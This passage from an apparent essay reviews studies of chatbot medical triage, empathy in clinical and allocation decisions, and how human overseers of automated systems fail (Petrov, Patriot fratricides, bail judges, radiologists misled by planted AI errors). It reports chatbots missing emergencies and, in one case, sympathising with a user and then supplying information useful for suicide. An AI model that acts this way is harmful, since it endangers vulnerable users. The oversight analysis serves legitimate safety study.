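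Companies have added safeguards that do not depend on the model's reply. ChatGPT Health can display a banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, an American helpline. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the banner with 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and it appeared reliably in only 4. In one pair of vignettes, a 27-year-old man had a method in mind and was asking for help. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when he described only his thoughts, but in none of 16 when his message also included normal blood test results, which had no bearing on his danger. The banner was also more reliable for a patient who had not thought about a method than for patients who had, even though the latter were at greater risk.

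The service gave this man the same advice with and without the blood tests, which was to see a professional within 24 to 48 hours. The physicians considered this acceptable. The safeguard failed even though the model's advice did not change, and an engineer could fix the safeguard without improving the model.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested a broader range of psychiatric emergencies, such as confusion, psychosis and severe self-neglect. It used 112 vignettes, a quarter of them emergencies, and models ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models underestimated the urgency in 23 of 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The true rate for similar cases could plausibly be between about 2% and 16%.

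This is a much better result than Moore and colleagues found, but the task was easier. Every message contained all the facts needed for the right answer, the median length was 564 words, and the prompt described the task as psychiatric triage. Removing the triage instructions barely changed the number of missed emergencies. Weilnhammer and colleagues did not test whether a chatbot would notice danger in a short message about something else. Two of them work for Microsoft, which makes a competing health assistant, and a third is a contractor there.

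The 23 misses resemble the asthma case. The models often recognised that a patient was deteriorating badly or could no longer protect himself, but chose the lower level because he had no active suicidal intent, was not violent, or lacked some other classic sign of an emergency. They reported high confidence in all 23.

Of the models' 786 wrong answers, 763 rated the case as more urgent than it was. The models did worst with patients who needed an assessment within a week, rating them correctly only 19.6% of the time. They still ranked patients by urgency fairly consistently, which suggests that their cut-offs were too low. Weilnhammer and colleagues worked out a correction for each model from one set of messages and applied it to differently worded messages about the same patients. This improved accuracy without increasing the number of missed emergencies. Too much caution is therefore fairly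 easy to correct, at least when the case is fully described. Changing a cut-off would help much less when a model has not connected a question about local geography with suicide.

### Familiar cases with changed facts

Changing the deciding fact in a well-known case can show whether a model is following the facts or a familiar pattern. Soffer and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning*, using a case in which parents refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds. The usual answer is that doctors may have to override them. In the altered version the parents had already agreed to the transfusion, but many of the models still recommended overriding the refusal.

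Soffer and colleagues also changed an old riddle in which a surgeon cannot operate on an injured boy because the boy is the surgeon's son. The usual answer, which people miss if they assume that surgeons are men, is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. The changed version stated explicitly that the surgeon was his father, but some commercial models, including ChatGPT, still answered that the surgeon was his mother. Missing information cannot explain the error, because the riddle gave the answer. Too little caution cannot explain such errors either, since overriding parents who have agreed protects nobody.

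Tomer Ullman's altered theory-of-mind tests of 2023, such as the one with the transparent container, had exposed the same weakness in an earlier generation of models. People have it too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer two, even though they know that Noah built it. They usually see the mistake at once when someone points it out, and a doctor with consenting parents in front of her would hardly go to court against them. But a tired doctor can still treat a patient as a typical case of a condition the patient does not have.

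ChatGPT Health's results fit the same explanation, since it recognised every textbook emergency but failed when the danger lay in how a patient was getting worse. According to the *Peer Review File* for the article by Ramaswamy and colleagues, one reviewer thought the missed emergencies probably reflected how often different kinds of case occur in the training data. This is a guess, because OpenAI does not publish that data. The newer models' success with the raised carbon dioxide is evidence that language models can do more than match familiar cases, but it does not show how they would handle the altered transfusion case. The published alterations may well be in the models' training data by now, so a fair test would need new ones.

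### Clinicians, symptom checkers and newer models

Clinicians also miss emergencies. Newman-Toker and colleagues (2022), reviewing studies for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, estimated that emergency departments misdiagnose about 5.7% of patients and miss about 17% of strokes, though emergency physicians' organisations disputed the methods. These figures are not directly comparable with a chatbot's 5.5% or 52%, because the physicians saw real patients, many with confusing symptoms, while the chatbots mostly received clear descriptions. But the physicians could also examine their patients and order tests.

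The triage studies mostly used clinicians to set the right answers, so they give only indirect evidence of how often clinicians would be wrong. Fifty clinicians rated the psychiatric vignettes for Weilnhammer and colleagues, and two clinicians rating the same vignette chose the same level only 63% of the time. They agreed less about the intermediate levels, where the chatbots also did worst, than about routine cases and emergencies. Of the cases that at least three-quarters of the clinicians rated as emergencies, the models missed 8.1%. Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician, writes in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that he thinks human clinicians are still better at real-world triage. That seems likely for a clinician who can see the patient, but none of these studies measured it.

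Without a chatbot, a person seeking medical advice at home at night would often use a search engine or an online symptom checker. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compares ChatGPT and Gemini with the online checker of NHS 111, the British health service's urgent-care line. Both chatbots recognised all five emergencies in the test. The checker, which follows fixed rules, recommended a call from a nurse for a patient with acute glaucoma who should have gone straight to hospital. Five cases are too few to show how often either chatbot would miss an emergency.

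The product matters as well as the model. In *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave the ChatGPT Health cases to OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that looks up medical literature before it answers. According to Weilnhammer and colleagues, it rated the urgency too low in 12.5% of its responses to emergency cases. All of these errors were in the versions without measurements, and it got a quarter of those wrong. OpenEvidence's trouble was therefore missing information, whereas ChatGPT Health made slightly more errors when it had the measurements.

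Newer models are not reliably better at recognising emergencies. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of four families. The share of psychiatric emergencies recognised rose by 7.1 percentage points from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 4.2 points from Grok-3 to Grok-4. It did not change from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and it fell by 3.6 points from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the newer Gemini was 25 points more accurate across all levels of urgency. Each model was tested on at most 28 emergencies, so each of these changes amounts to one or two cases. In the test by Hua and colleagues, GPT-5.5 without the short instruction missed 8 of 51 urgent cases, while the smaller and older GPT-5.4 Mini missed 3. GPT-5.4 Mini also wrongly recommended urgent care more often (26.6% of the time, against 18.3% for GPT-5.5), so it may have missed fewer urgent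 cases due more to caution than to a better understanding of them.

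## Whether empathy improves life-and-death decisions

Whether empathy improves life-and-death decisions seems to depend on what one means by empathy, and on whether the decision concerns one person or several who need the same help. A doctor who felt some of the wheezing man's fear might have sent him to hospital at once, even with a carbon dioxide reading close to normal. Cases like his may suggest that empathy leads to better decisions, and psychologists have tested parts of that idea on people.

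### Bloom's case against empathy

Paul Bloom made the best-known case against empathy in his book *Against Empathy* (2016). He mainly objects to sharing other people's feelings. In a talk on the book, also titled *Against Empathy* (Carnegie Council, 2016), he says he has nothing against understanding what people think and feel. He therefore rejects one part of Coplan's definition and keeps most of the rest.

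Bloom argues that sharing another person's feelings makes people kinder to that person, but that they usually do this for someone near, attractive or similar to them. In one experiment he describes, male football fans watched another man receive electric shocks. When they believed he supported their own team, the brain areas that respond to their own pain became active. When they believed he supported a rival team, that response fell and areas linked to pleasure became active. *Empathy Is a Moral Force*, a chapter that defends empathy, concedes that it reliably collapses across differences of race, politics and age, and even between groups that experimenters have just made up.

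Bloom also thinks that empathy is insensitive to numbers. He imagines a vaccine programme in which one girl falls ill and dies. Officials would probably close the programme even if it was saving many other children, because people can feel for the girl and her family but not for unknown children whose deaths were prevented. Driverless cars raise the same problem, since people can identify a pedestrian killed by a robotaxi but not those spared by a lower crash rate. Still, attention to a single case can be useful. The Atlanta video showed one school bus, and within a month federal regulators were investigating a fault that would never have shown up in the crash rate.

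Bloom would replace empathy with rational compassion. Yale Alumni Magazine's *The dark side of empathy* quotes him describing compassion as "a more distanced love and kindness and concern for others", and he wants reasoning about consequences to guide it. The American Scholar's review, *Against Empathy*, criticizes him for calling whatever he finds reasonable "compassionate". This seems fair, because if compassion is right by definition, it can never do worse than empathy. But part of his argument can be tested without defining compassion. If he is right, people who feel one person's distress will distribute scarce help less fairly than people who do not.

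### The girl on the waiting list

*Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson et al., 1995) reports two experiments that tested this. In the better-known one, participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a terminally ill girl waiting for help from a charity. The help would relieve her suffering but could not save her life, and the children ahead of her had stronger claims. Participants did not know that the researchers had invented Sheri.

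One group was told to listen objectively. The other was told to imagine Sheri's feelings and to "feel the full impact of what this child has been through". Everyone could then move her up the list, which would make other children wait longer. Hot Air's *Why empathy is bad* (2016) reports from Bloom's book that three-quarters of the high-empathy group wanted to move her up, compared with one-third of the low-empathy group. The instruction therefore changed the decision of roughly four people in ten.

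Both groups heard the same interview, so empathy gave no one extra information about Sheri or the children ahead of her. It only made her matter more to the people who felt it. In the expected-utility model, it changed their utilities but not their credences.

In the other experiment, participants acted as supervisors and assigned workers to tasks. Those who felt empathy for one worker were more likely to favour that worker, even though they agreed with the other participants that doing so was less fair and less moral. Empathy gave them a motive strong enough to compete with fairness, but did not make them think partiality was right.

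Favouritism might be harder to notice on a hospital ward. *The Scarecrow and the Tin Man* (Loewenstein and Small, 2007) describes how people who feel sympathy for a victim readily find reasons why that victim deserves help. A doctor who had convinced himself that there was a clinical reason to move a patient up the priority list would see nothing unfair about it.

The Sheri experiment is weaker evidence about real hospitals than about people in general. The participants had no medical training, had no colleagues to answer to, and heard from only one child. Hearing from every child on the list might have partly balanced their sympathies, though a real doctor also knows some patients on a list much better than others.

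The experiment also assumes that the list was fair. Loewenstein and Small cite the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's example of Huckleberry Finn, who wrongly believes he ought to hand over Jim, an escaped slave, but his sympathy for Jim stops him. Bennett's opposite example is Heinrich Himmler, who felt intense pity for the people he was having murdered but suppressed it. If a waiting list favoured children whose parents could spend all day on the telephone to the clinic, someone who moved Sheri up might well be correcting an injustice, but they could not know from empathy alone whether they were.

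### One child or eight

Bloom's claim about numbers relies partly on the identifiable-victim effect, the tendency to give more to a victim one knows something about than to anonymous victims. In *The "identified victim" effect* (2005), Kogut and Ritov varied whether an appeal was for one sick child or eight, and whether it included identifying details such as a picture. The effect appeared mainly in appeals for one child, where identifying details raised contributions considerably.

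Later evidence is much less favourable. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated one of these studies with 1,835 Americans, compared with 120 participants in the original. Participants were asked how much of an imaginary $5 they would give towards a drug that could save the child or children. The number of children, the identifying details and the combination of the two made no detectable difference. An earlier meta-analysis of 41 effects had found a correlation of only 0.05, which corresponds to 0.25% of the variation in giving. A reanalysis that allowed for unpublished studies put the effect close to zero. Bloom's 2016 statement that numerous experiments show people caring more about one person than about eight now looks too confident.

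However, if the number of children made no difference in the replication, participants offered about as much to save one child as to save eight. This may be partly because nobody saw both appeals. In *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (2005), Kogut and Ritov found that people gave more to a single identified child than to a group when they considered only one appeal, but tended to choose the group when they had to decide between the two. An official who can see the whole waiting list is thus better placed than a doctor at one bedside to take the other patients into account.

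### Sharing pain without knowing what someone wants

Empathy can also mislead when only one person's life is at stake. The three experiments in *Empathy affects tradeoffs between life's quality and duration* described someone in extreme pain after a life-threatening accident. Participants judged whether it would be better for rescuers to save the person, prolonging both life and suffering, or for the person to die. Those who felt more empathy were more inclined to prefer death, and they preferred it more for a friend than for a stranger.

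They may have been right about some victims, but another person's pain is probably easier to feel than their wish to see their children grow up. Someone who feels only the pain may choose death for a patient who would rather live with it. The heart patient's doctor avoided this mistake because his empathy led him to ask her a question.

People's own condition also affects what they think others are feeling. Loewenstein and Small describe a study at a health club in which researchers asked people whether hikers lost overnight would suffer more from hunger or thirst. Those who were thirsty after exercise were more likely to say thirst. In another study, tired participants were more willing to accept tiredness as a student's reason for not preparing for a test. A nurse's sense of a patient's distress might therefore change during a long shift even if the patient's condition did not. This is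 noise in Kahneman's sense, and it comes from the empathy that is supposed to make her judgement more sensitive.

### Whether people without empathy are dangerous

Montemayor and colleagues drew a comparison between psychopathic patients and machines that recognise feelings without sharing them. Bloom's reading of the evidence makes the comparison less alarming, because he says that low empathy does not predict violence, while past violence and poor self-control predict it well.

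This does not make an unfeeling machine safe. People with little empathy may still behave well out of guilt, shame, concern for their reputation or a wish to improve the world, which Bloom lists as alternatives to empathy. A machine presumably has none of these motives either, so only its design and the people who control it can keep it from doing harm.

More empathic people seem more likely to help in an emergency. BPS Research Digest (2016) reports that 7% of 1,067 eligible passers-by stopped at a staged bicycle accident. Among the 55 who later agreed to answer questions, the helpers averaged 56 out of 80 for empathy and the others averaged 20. The gap is large, but these 55 weren't typical of the passers-by, since 29% of them had helped. Having just helped a stranger may also have made people describe themselves as more empathic.

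Bloom's opposition between empathy and reason may be too sharp. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary people with organ donors and effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. In *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, they argue that empathy and reasoning work together. But they studied who becomes an altruist, and a generous person can still misjudge which patient is in most danger.

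### Doctors' empathy and their patients' health

Bloom thinks that feeling patients' suffering burns doctors out and is bad for patients too. His uncle, who had cancer, liked doctors who were calm, confident and honest, and who did not mirror his anxiety. But Bloom approves of "empathy training" at medical schools because he thinks it mostly teaches doctors to listen and to treat patients with respect.

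The best-known studies of doctors' empathy measured something close to what he approves of. They used the Jefferson Scale of Empathy, a questionnaire on which doctors rate themselves. It mainly concerns understanding a patient's experience and communicating that understanding, rather than feeling the patient's pain. In *Physicians' Empathy and Clinical Outcomes for Diabetic Patients* (2011), Hojat and colleagues compared the scores of 29 American family doctors with the records of 891 patients. Blood sugar was well controlled in 56% of patients whose doctors had high scores and in 40% of those whose doctors had low scores.

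*The Relationship Between Physician Empathy and Disease Complications* (Del Canale et al., 2012) reports a larger study of 242 doctors and 20,961 diabetic patients in Parma, Italy. It counted hospital admissions over a year for acute complications, including ketoacidosis, one of the emergencies in the ChatGPT Health test.

| Doctor's empathy score | Admissions per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| High | 4.0 |
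| Moderate | 7.1 |
| Low | 6.5 |

If empathy caused the whole difference in admissions between patients of high-scoring and low-scoring doctors, moving 400 patients from low scorers to high scorers would prevent one admission a year. But patients of moderate scorers did slightly worse than patients of low scorers, which would be unexpected if each increase in empathy helped.

Neither study assigned patients to doctors at random. Patients who look after themselves may seek out doctors they get on with, and a doctor with fewer patients may have more time both to listen and to check blood tests. A doctor whose patients are doing well may also find it easier to think of himself as empathic. The 891 patients in the American study shared only 29 doctors, so they are much less informative than their number suggests, and a few unusually well-run practices could produce much of the gap.

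In *Association Between Primary Care Practitioner Empathy and Risk of Cardiovascular Events and All-Cause Mortality*, Dambha-Miller and colleagues (2019) asked people in England with newly diagnosed diabetes to rate their practitioners' empathy, then followed them for about ten years. Patients who gave better ratings had a 40% to 50% lower risk of dying than those who gave the lowest. Factors other than empathy may explain some or all of this difference. For instance, someone who is already frail or depressed may find a doctor colder and may also die sooner.

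Randomised trials avoid most of these problems, and they show smaller benefits. *The Influence of the Patient-Clinician Relationship on Healthcare Outcomes* (Kelley et al., 2014) combined 13 trials that changed how clinicians related to patients. The average benefit was 0.11 standard deviations, which means a random patient from the intervention group would do better than one from the comparison group about 53% of the time. The trials changed more than empathy, so the benefit may have come partly from something else, such as clearer explanations.

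Better health among an empathic doctor's patients also does not show that he made better decisions. He might prescribe exactly what a less empathic colleague would, to patients who are more willing to take it. This would benefit the patients, but it would not be a reason to prefer his judgement about who needs hospital treatment.

### Compassionate replies from machines

People often rate AI-written replies as more empathic than human ones. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howick et al., 2025) reviewed 15 studies that compared chatbots with health professionals, and the chatbots got higher empathy ratings in 13. In the studies whose results could be combined, their advantage was roughly two points on a ten-point scale. The studies compared only text, so the professionals could not use their voices or faces.

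In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), Ovsyannikova and colleagues showed 556 people replies to descriptions of personal experiences. AI wrote some of the replies and people wrote the rest. In one experiment, those people were trained crisis responders. Participants preferred the AI replies and rated them as more compassionate, even when they knew which ones AI had written. A crisis responder working through a night of calls may well write a shorter, flatter reply than a model, which doesn't tire.

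In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin and colleagues (2025) used AI to write empathic replies to people's emotional situations, then attributed the same replies to either a person or an AI. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, people found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them. The difference was greatest for replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Participants also valued a reply less if they merely suspected that its supposed human author had used AI.

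These findings are compatible. If an AI's wording adds one point to a rating and the AI label takes away 0.4, the AI still scores 0.6 higher than the human, although people would have rated the same words even higher from a human.

Neither finding shows whether a machine decides better or worse than a person. Ratings measure how a reply comes across. The chatbots that expressed sympathy to a user about losing a job and then supplied information useful for suicide might have scored well for compassion on their first sentence. A blunt reply such as "call an ambulance now" might score badly even if it saved the patient. Labels show the problem even more clearly, because changing the name on a reply does not change how correct its advice is.

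*In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) found a similar gap between trust and performance. Its 320 participants judged descriptions of how an AI might help plan meals or set prison sentences. They trusted a process more if its description promised information about how the model had been trained and tested, including the model's accuracy, even though the description did not say what that accuracy was.

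A patient's impressions can still affect her outcome. If she feels less cared for because advice is labelled as coming from an AI, she may leave out an important symptom or ignore good advice. To test this, researchers would have to give patients the same advice under different labels and record what they disclosed and whether they went to hospital. A hospital that hid the label to get better results would face Montemayor and colleagues' charge of manipulation.

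### Listening to patients and choosing between them

The doctor's empathy revealed a new fact in the heart patient's case, but not in Sheri's. Suppose an intensive-care unit has one free bed. A woman whom the doctor has comforted all night has a 40% chance of survival without the bed and a 60% chance with it. A man who has just arrived has a 20% chance without it and a 70% chance with it. The bed would raise her chance by 20 percentage points and his by 50, so giving it to her because the doctor cannot bear her fear would save 0.3 fewer lives on average. But if she trusts the doctor enough to mention a symptom that lowers her estimated chance without the bed to 5%, the bed would raise her chance by 55 points, and she should have it.

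A hospital could try to keep the information and avoid the favouritism by having the bedside doctor record what he learns and letting a colleague who has met neither patient choose between them. The doctor could still exaggerate his patient's symptoms, as Loewenstein and Small would predict, so the colleague would need some way to check them. A model could also make the choice, since it has no bond with either patient. But a language model learns from human writing, so a moving story in one patient's notes might still bias its choice. Hospitals could test for this by adding a story like Sheri's, with no new medical facts, to one patient's record and seeing whether the ranking changed.

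Separating the roles makes less sense when no other patient needs the bed and the right decision depends on what the patient wants. Empathy is then unlikely to make the decision unfair. The risk is greater in a case like Woodson's, where the judge must also remember the victim, who is not there to speak.

A crash leaves no time for any of this, but empathy can still matter afterwards. It may have helped determine whether anyone stopped for the fallen cyclist. A driverless taxi might drive around him because its task never included stopping for injured strangers. But its engineers could program every car in the fleet to stop and call for help, whereas about 93% of the people in the experiment walked on.

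## Whether a human overseer supplies the missing judgement

Many institutions want a machine to handle the routine cases while a person catches the exceptions and answers for the result. This works best when the two make different mistakes. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, giving the ordinary cases to the model and the unusual ones to doctors led to fewer serious errors than either made alone. An overseer might also spot the broken leg that a formula has no input for, and she can listen to a patient who objects. If someone dies, she can explain why and may lose her job over it, which partly closes Sparrow's responsibility gap.

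An overseer can do all this only under fairly demanding conditions. She needs time to look at a case before the machine acts on it. She needs information that the machine lacks or has misread, because otherwise she will mostly repeat its mistakes or add her own. She needs the skill to tell a real exception from a case that merely looks odd, and the authority to stop the machine without waiting for a manager to agree. She also needs a reason to disagree. If her employer complains about every delay and never hears about the errors she prevents, approving will always be easier. Even an overseer who makes the final decision can be wrong, as the remote worker in Austin was about the school bus.

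Better machines make some of these conditions harder to meet. If a model makes one serious error in 10,000 cases and a nurse reviews 50 cases a day, she will see an error about once every 200 working days. She gets hardly any practice at recognising errors, and on most days checking carefully makes no difference.

### Petrov and the Patriot crews

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off at a secret Soviet command centre and a display indicated an American missile launch. Within minutes the early-warning system was reporting five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his commander that the warning was false. He was right. A satellite had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as a launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015).

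Physics Today reports that his main reason was the number of missiles. He expected a real first strike to be a barrage that would cripple the Soviet Union, and five missiles could not do that. He also trusted ground radar more than the satellites. The radar showed nothing, although it could not have detected missiles until well after a launch.

Petrov later said he had thought the chances that the warning was real were only 50–50. Even that took considerable doubt, because he told TIME that the system's builders had meant to rule out false alarms, and that it reported the launches with the highest degree of certainty. Suppose he began by giving the warning a 98% chance of being real. If a real attack had a 1% chance of starting with just five missiles, and a faulty satellite had a 50% chance of reporting so few, the small number would bring him down to about even odds. These figures are invented,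 but they show how one piece of context could remove nearly all of his confidence in the machine.

At even odds, the choice depends on how bad each mistake would be. Petrov gave differing accounts of whether he weighed the consequences. He told TIME he did not want to be the one responsible for a third world war. In the interview that the Los Angeles Times carried, he said he had no time to think about that and was only trying to decide whether the computer was reliable. Both interviews were about 32 years after the event, so neither establishes whether his values or his reading of the evidence determined his decision.

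In 2003, during the first weeks of the Iraq war, the crew of an American Patriot air-defence battery faced a similar decision and made the opposite choice. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a British jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. They queried the jet's identification transponder and got no reply, most likely because of a power failure that the jet's crew did not know about. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the jet.

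Ten days later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the battery reported the supposed missile to a coordination centre, but the second group of people there made the same mistake, according to a military summary in the AI Incident Database.

The American investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the British jet, because it had followed its procedures and rules of engagement (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004)). *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) also warns against blaming the crews too much. Hawley, a researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory, traces the errors to decisions that others made years earlier. Patriot's designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without checking whether people could do it. Tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified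 aircraft, but the crews' training did not include this information and consisted mostly of rote drills. The crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Hawley calls the result automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately.

Petrov knew what a real attack should look like, so he noticed that this one looked wrong. The Patriot crew had trained on generic threats and had little practice with false alarms. They too could have had grounds for doubt. Defense Science Board (2005), a summary by a panel that advises the Pentagon, reports about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft in 30 days and only nine enemy missiles that Patriot had to engage. All nine were ballistic missiles, not the kind the crew thought they saw. But the crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider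 picture of the airspace. The British board of inquiry thought they would have been more likely to recognise the jet if they had had a better picture.

The risk of waiting was also different. If the Patriot crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed, but they believed that a missile was about to hit them. Petrov could expect the radar to confirm or refute the warning within minutes. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, says that the Soviet leaders would have waited for the radar whatever Petrov reported. If so, Petrov was one of several safeguards, unlike the Patriot crew, who were the last one.

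Petrov's single decision is too little evidence that people reliably catch a machine's errors. No American attack ever came, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without thinking would also have been right. The Patriot crews who trusted the system were right in nine engagements out of eleven, and none of the nine enemy missiles hurt anyone. More sceptical crews might have spared the two jets but let a missile through. The problem has persisted since 2003 despite newer equipment. New Lines Magazine reports that in December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American jet over the Red Sea that had been misidentified as a Houthi missile, though both airmen survived.

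### Judges who override an algorithm

Courts provide far more cases to study than wars do. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant and recommended release or detention before trial. The judges could disagree, and did so in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

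The researchers had to solve two problems to find out whether these overrides helped. The first was that a strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one just because she releases fewer people, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who releases 80 of every 100 defendants with an algorithm that releases the 80 it scores as least risky. The second was that nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done. Cases went to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

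About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by flipping a coin. On average, their discretion raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. Misconduct mostly meant a new arrest or a missed court date, so most of these decisions were not safety-critical. But the results were similar when the researchers counted only new violent crime.

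The other 10%, about six judges, did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Bloom worries about this kind of reaction to a single vivid case.

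Meehl's broken-leg skill therefore exists, but it may be rare. It is also hard to recognise in advance, because the better judges resembled the others in experience and politics. The one notable difference was that far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. A court can eventually identify the better judges from their records, since each judge in the study had about 600 cases. An officer who oversees a weapon may never face two real decisions of the same kind, so there may be no comparable record to judge them by.

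The study doesn't show how well judges would decide if they listened to defendants. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which tended to last less than five minutes, and they seldom asked the defendant anything. Kidder and colleagues could fairly reply that the study therefore didn't test empathy. But most real oversight is probably closer to a hurried look at a file than to a long conversation.

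A recommendation also changes the risk a judge takes by disagreeing. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared judges' decisions with and without a recommendation. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. One plausible reason is that a judge who releases someone can share the blame if things go wrong, but only if the algorithm recommended release.

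More public scrutiny does not seem to correct this. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges followed advice to detain much more often just before re-election, then returned to normal shortly afterwards, while misconduct hardly changed. Holding people accountable for results may therefore lead them to protect themselves without improving their decisions.

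### People and machines in teams

Researchers have tested many other combinations of people and machines. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for 420 papers, covering only generative AI. Almost none of these papers were in the earlier analysis. The table gives the average performance of the combinations in standard deviations.

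| | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 analysis | 0.64 better | 0.23 worse |
| 2026 analysis | 0.53 better | 0.35 worse |

A machine's advice usually improves people's work, but on average the better of the two working alone, person or machine, does better still. A hospital that compares doctors who use a model with doctors who don't will see only the improvement. It also has to test the model alone to find out whether the doctors are adding anything.

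The average in the 2024 analysis combines two opposite results. Human-AI combinations did better than the stronger party alone by 0.46 standard deviations when that party was the human, but worse by 0.54 when it was the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks. At identifying birds in pictures, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. If they are right, a human overseer will help least on the tasks where the machine is strongest, which are also the tasks for which institutions will most want to use it.

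The experiments are weaker evidence against dividing work between people and machines than they may appear. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final choice after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and machines separate parts of the task from the start. Those combinations did slightly better than people or machines alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that divided the work did better than those that did not. This is encouraging for a hospital that wants its model to decide ordinary cases and refer unusual ones to a person, but not for one that wants a nurse to approve every decision the model makes.

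The 2026 results are provisional. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons could show whether the combination beat the AI alone. Both analyses also mix very different tasks, most of which posed no risk of death.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

A human overseer is useful mainly when the machine is wrong, so experimenters sometimes plant errors to see who catches them. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. To win the radiologists' trust, the experimenters made its first 10 suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists rated a mammogram correctly.

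| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Experience helped, but a hospital that relied on the least experienced readers to catch the machine's errors would have missed four out of five. The experimenters made up the suggestions and made 30% of them wrong, an error rate no hospital should accept in a product. Radiologists would see fewer errors with a better product, but they would probably trust it more.

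A trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025 tested the same weakness with a language model (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The physicians had training in AI and could decide whether to use the model's advice. One group received ChatGPT-4o recommendations with deliberate errors in some of the cases, and the other received recommendations without errors. The group given flawed advice diagnosed less accurately. Some of that gap must come from losing good advice rather than being misled by bad advice, and separating the two effects would require a third group with no advice. Still, training and the freedom to ignore the model were not enough to protect the physicians.

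Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and give a model's advice too little weight. In a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, those who could consult a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those who could not scored 74%, a difference that may be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a similar result in a study of radiologists, who underweighted the AI's predictions and treated them as independent of their own opinions when the two overlapped.

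Telling overseers to be more sceptical will therefore not solve the problem, because they would reject more good advice along with the bad.

Doctors may behave differently with their own patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, in which researchers looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. Their notes were almost indistinguishable from those of physicians who worked without it, and their diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show whether the physicians would have caught a dangerous suggestion.

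### Article 14 and meaningful human control

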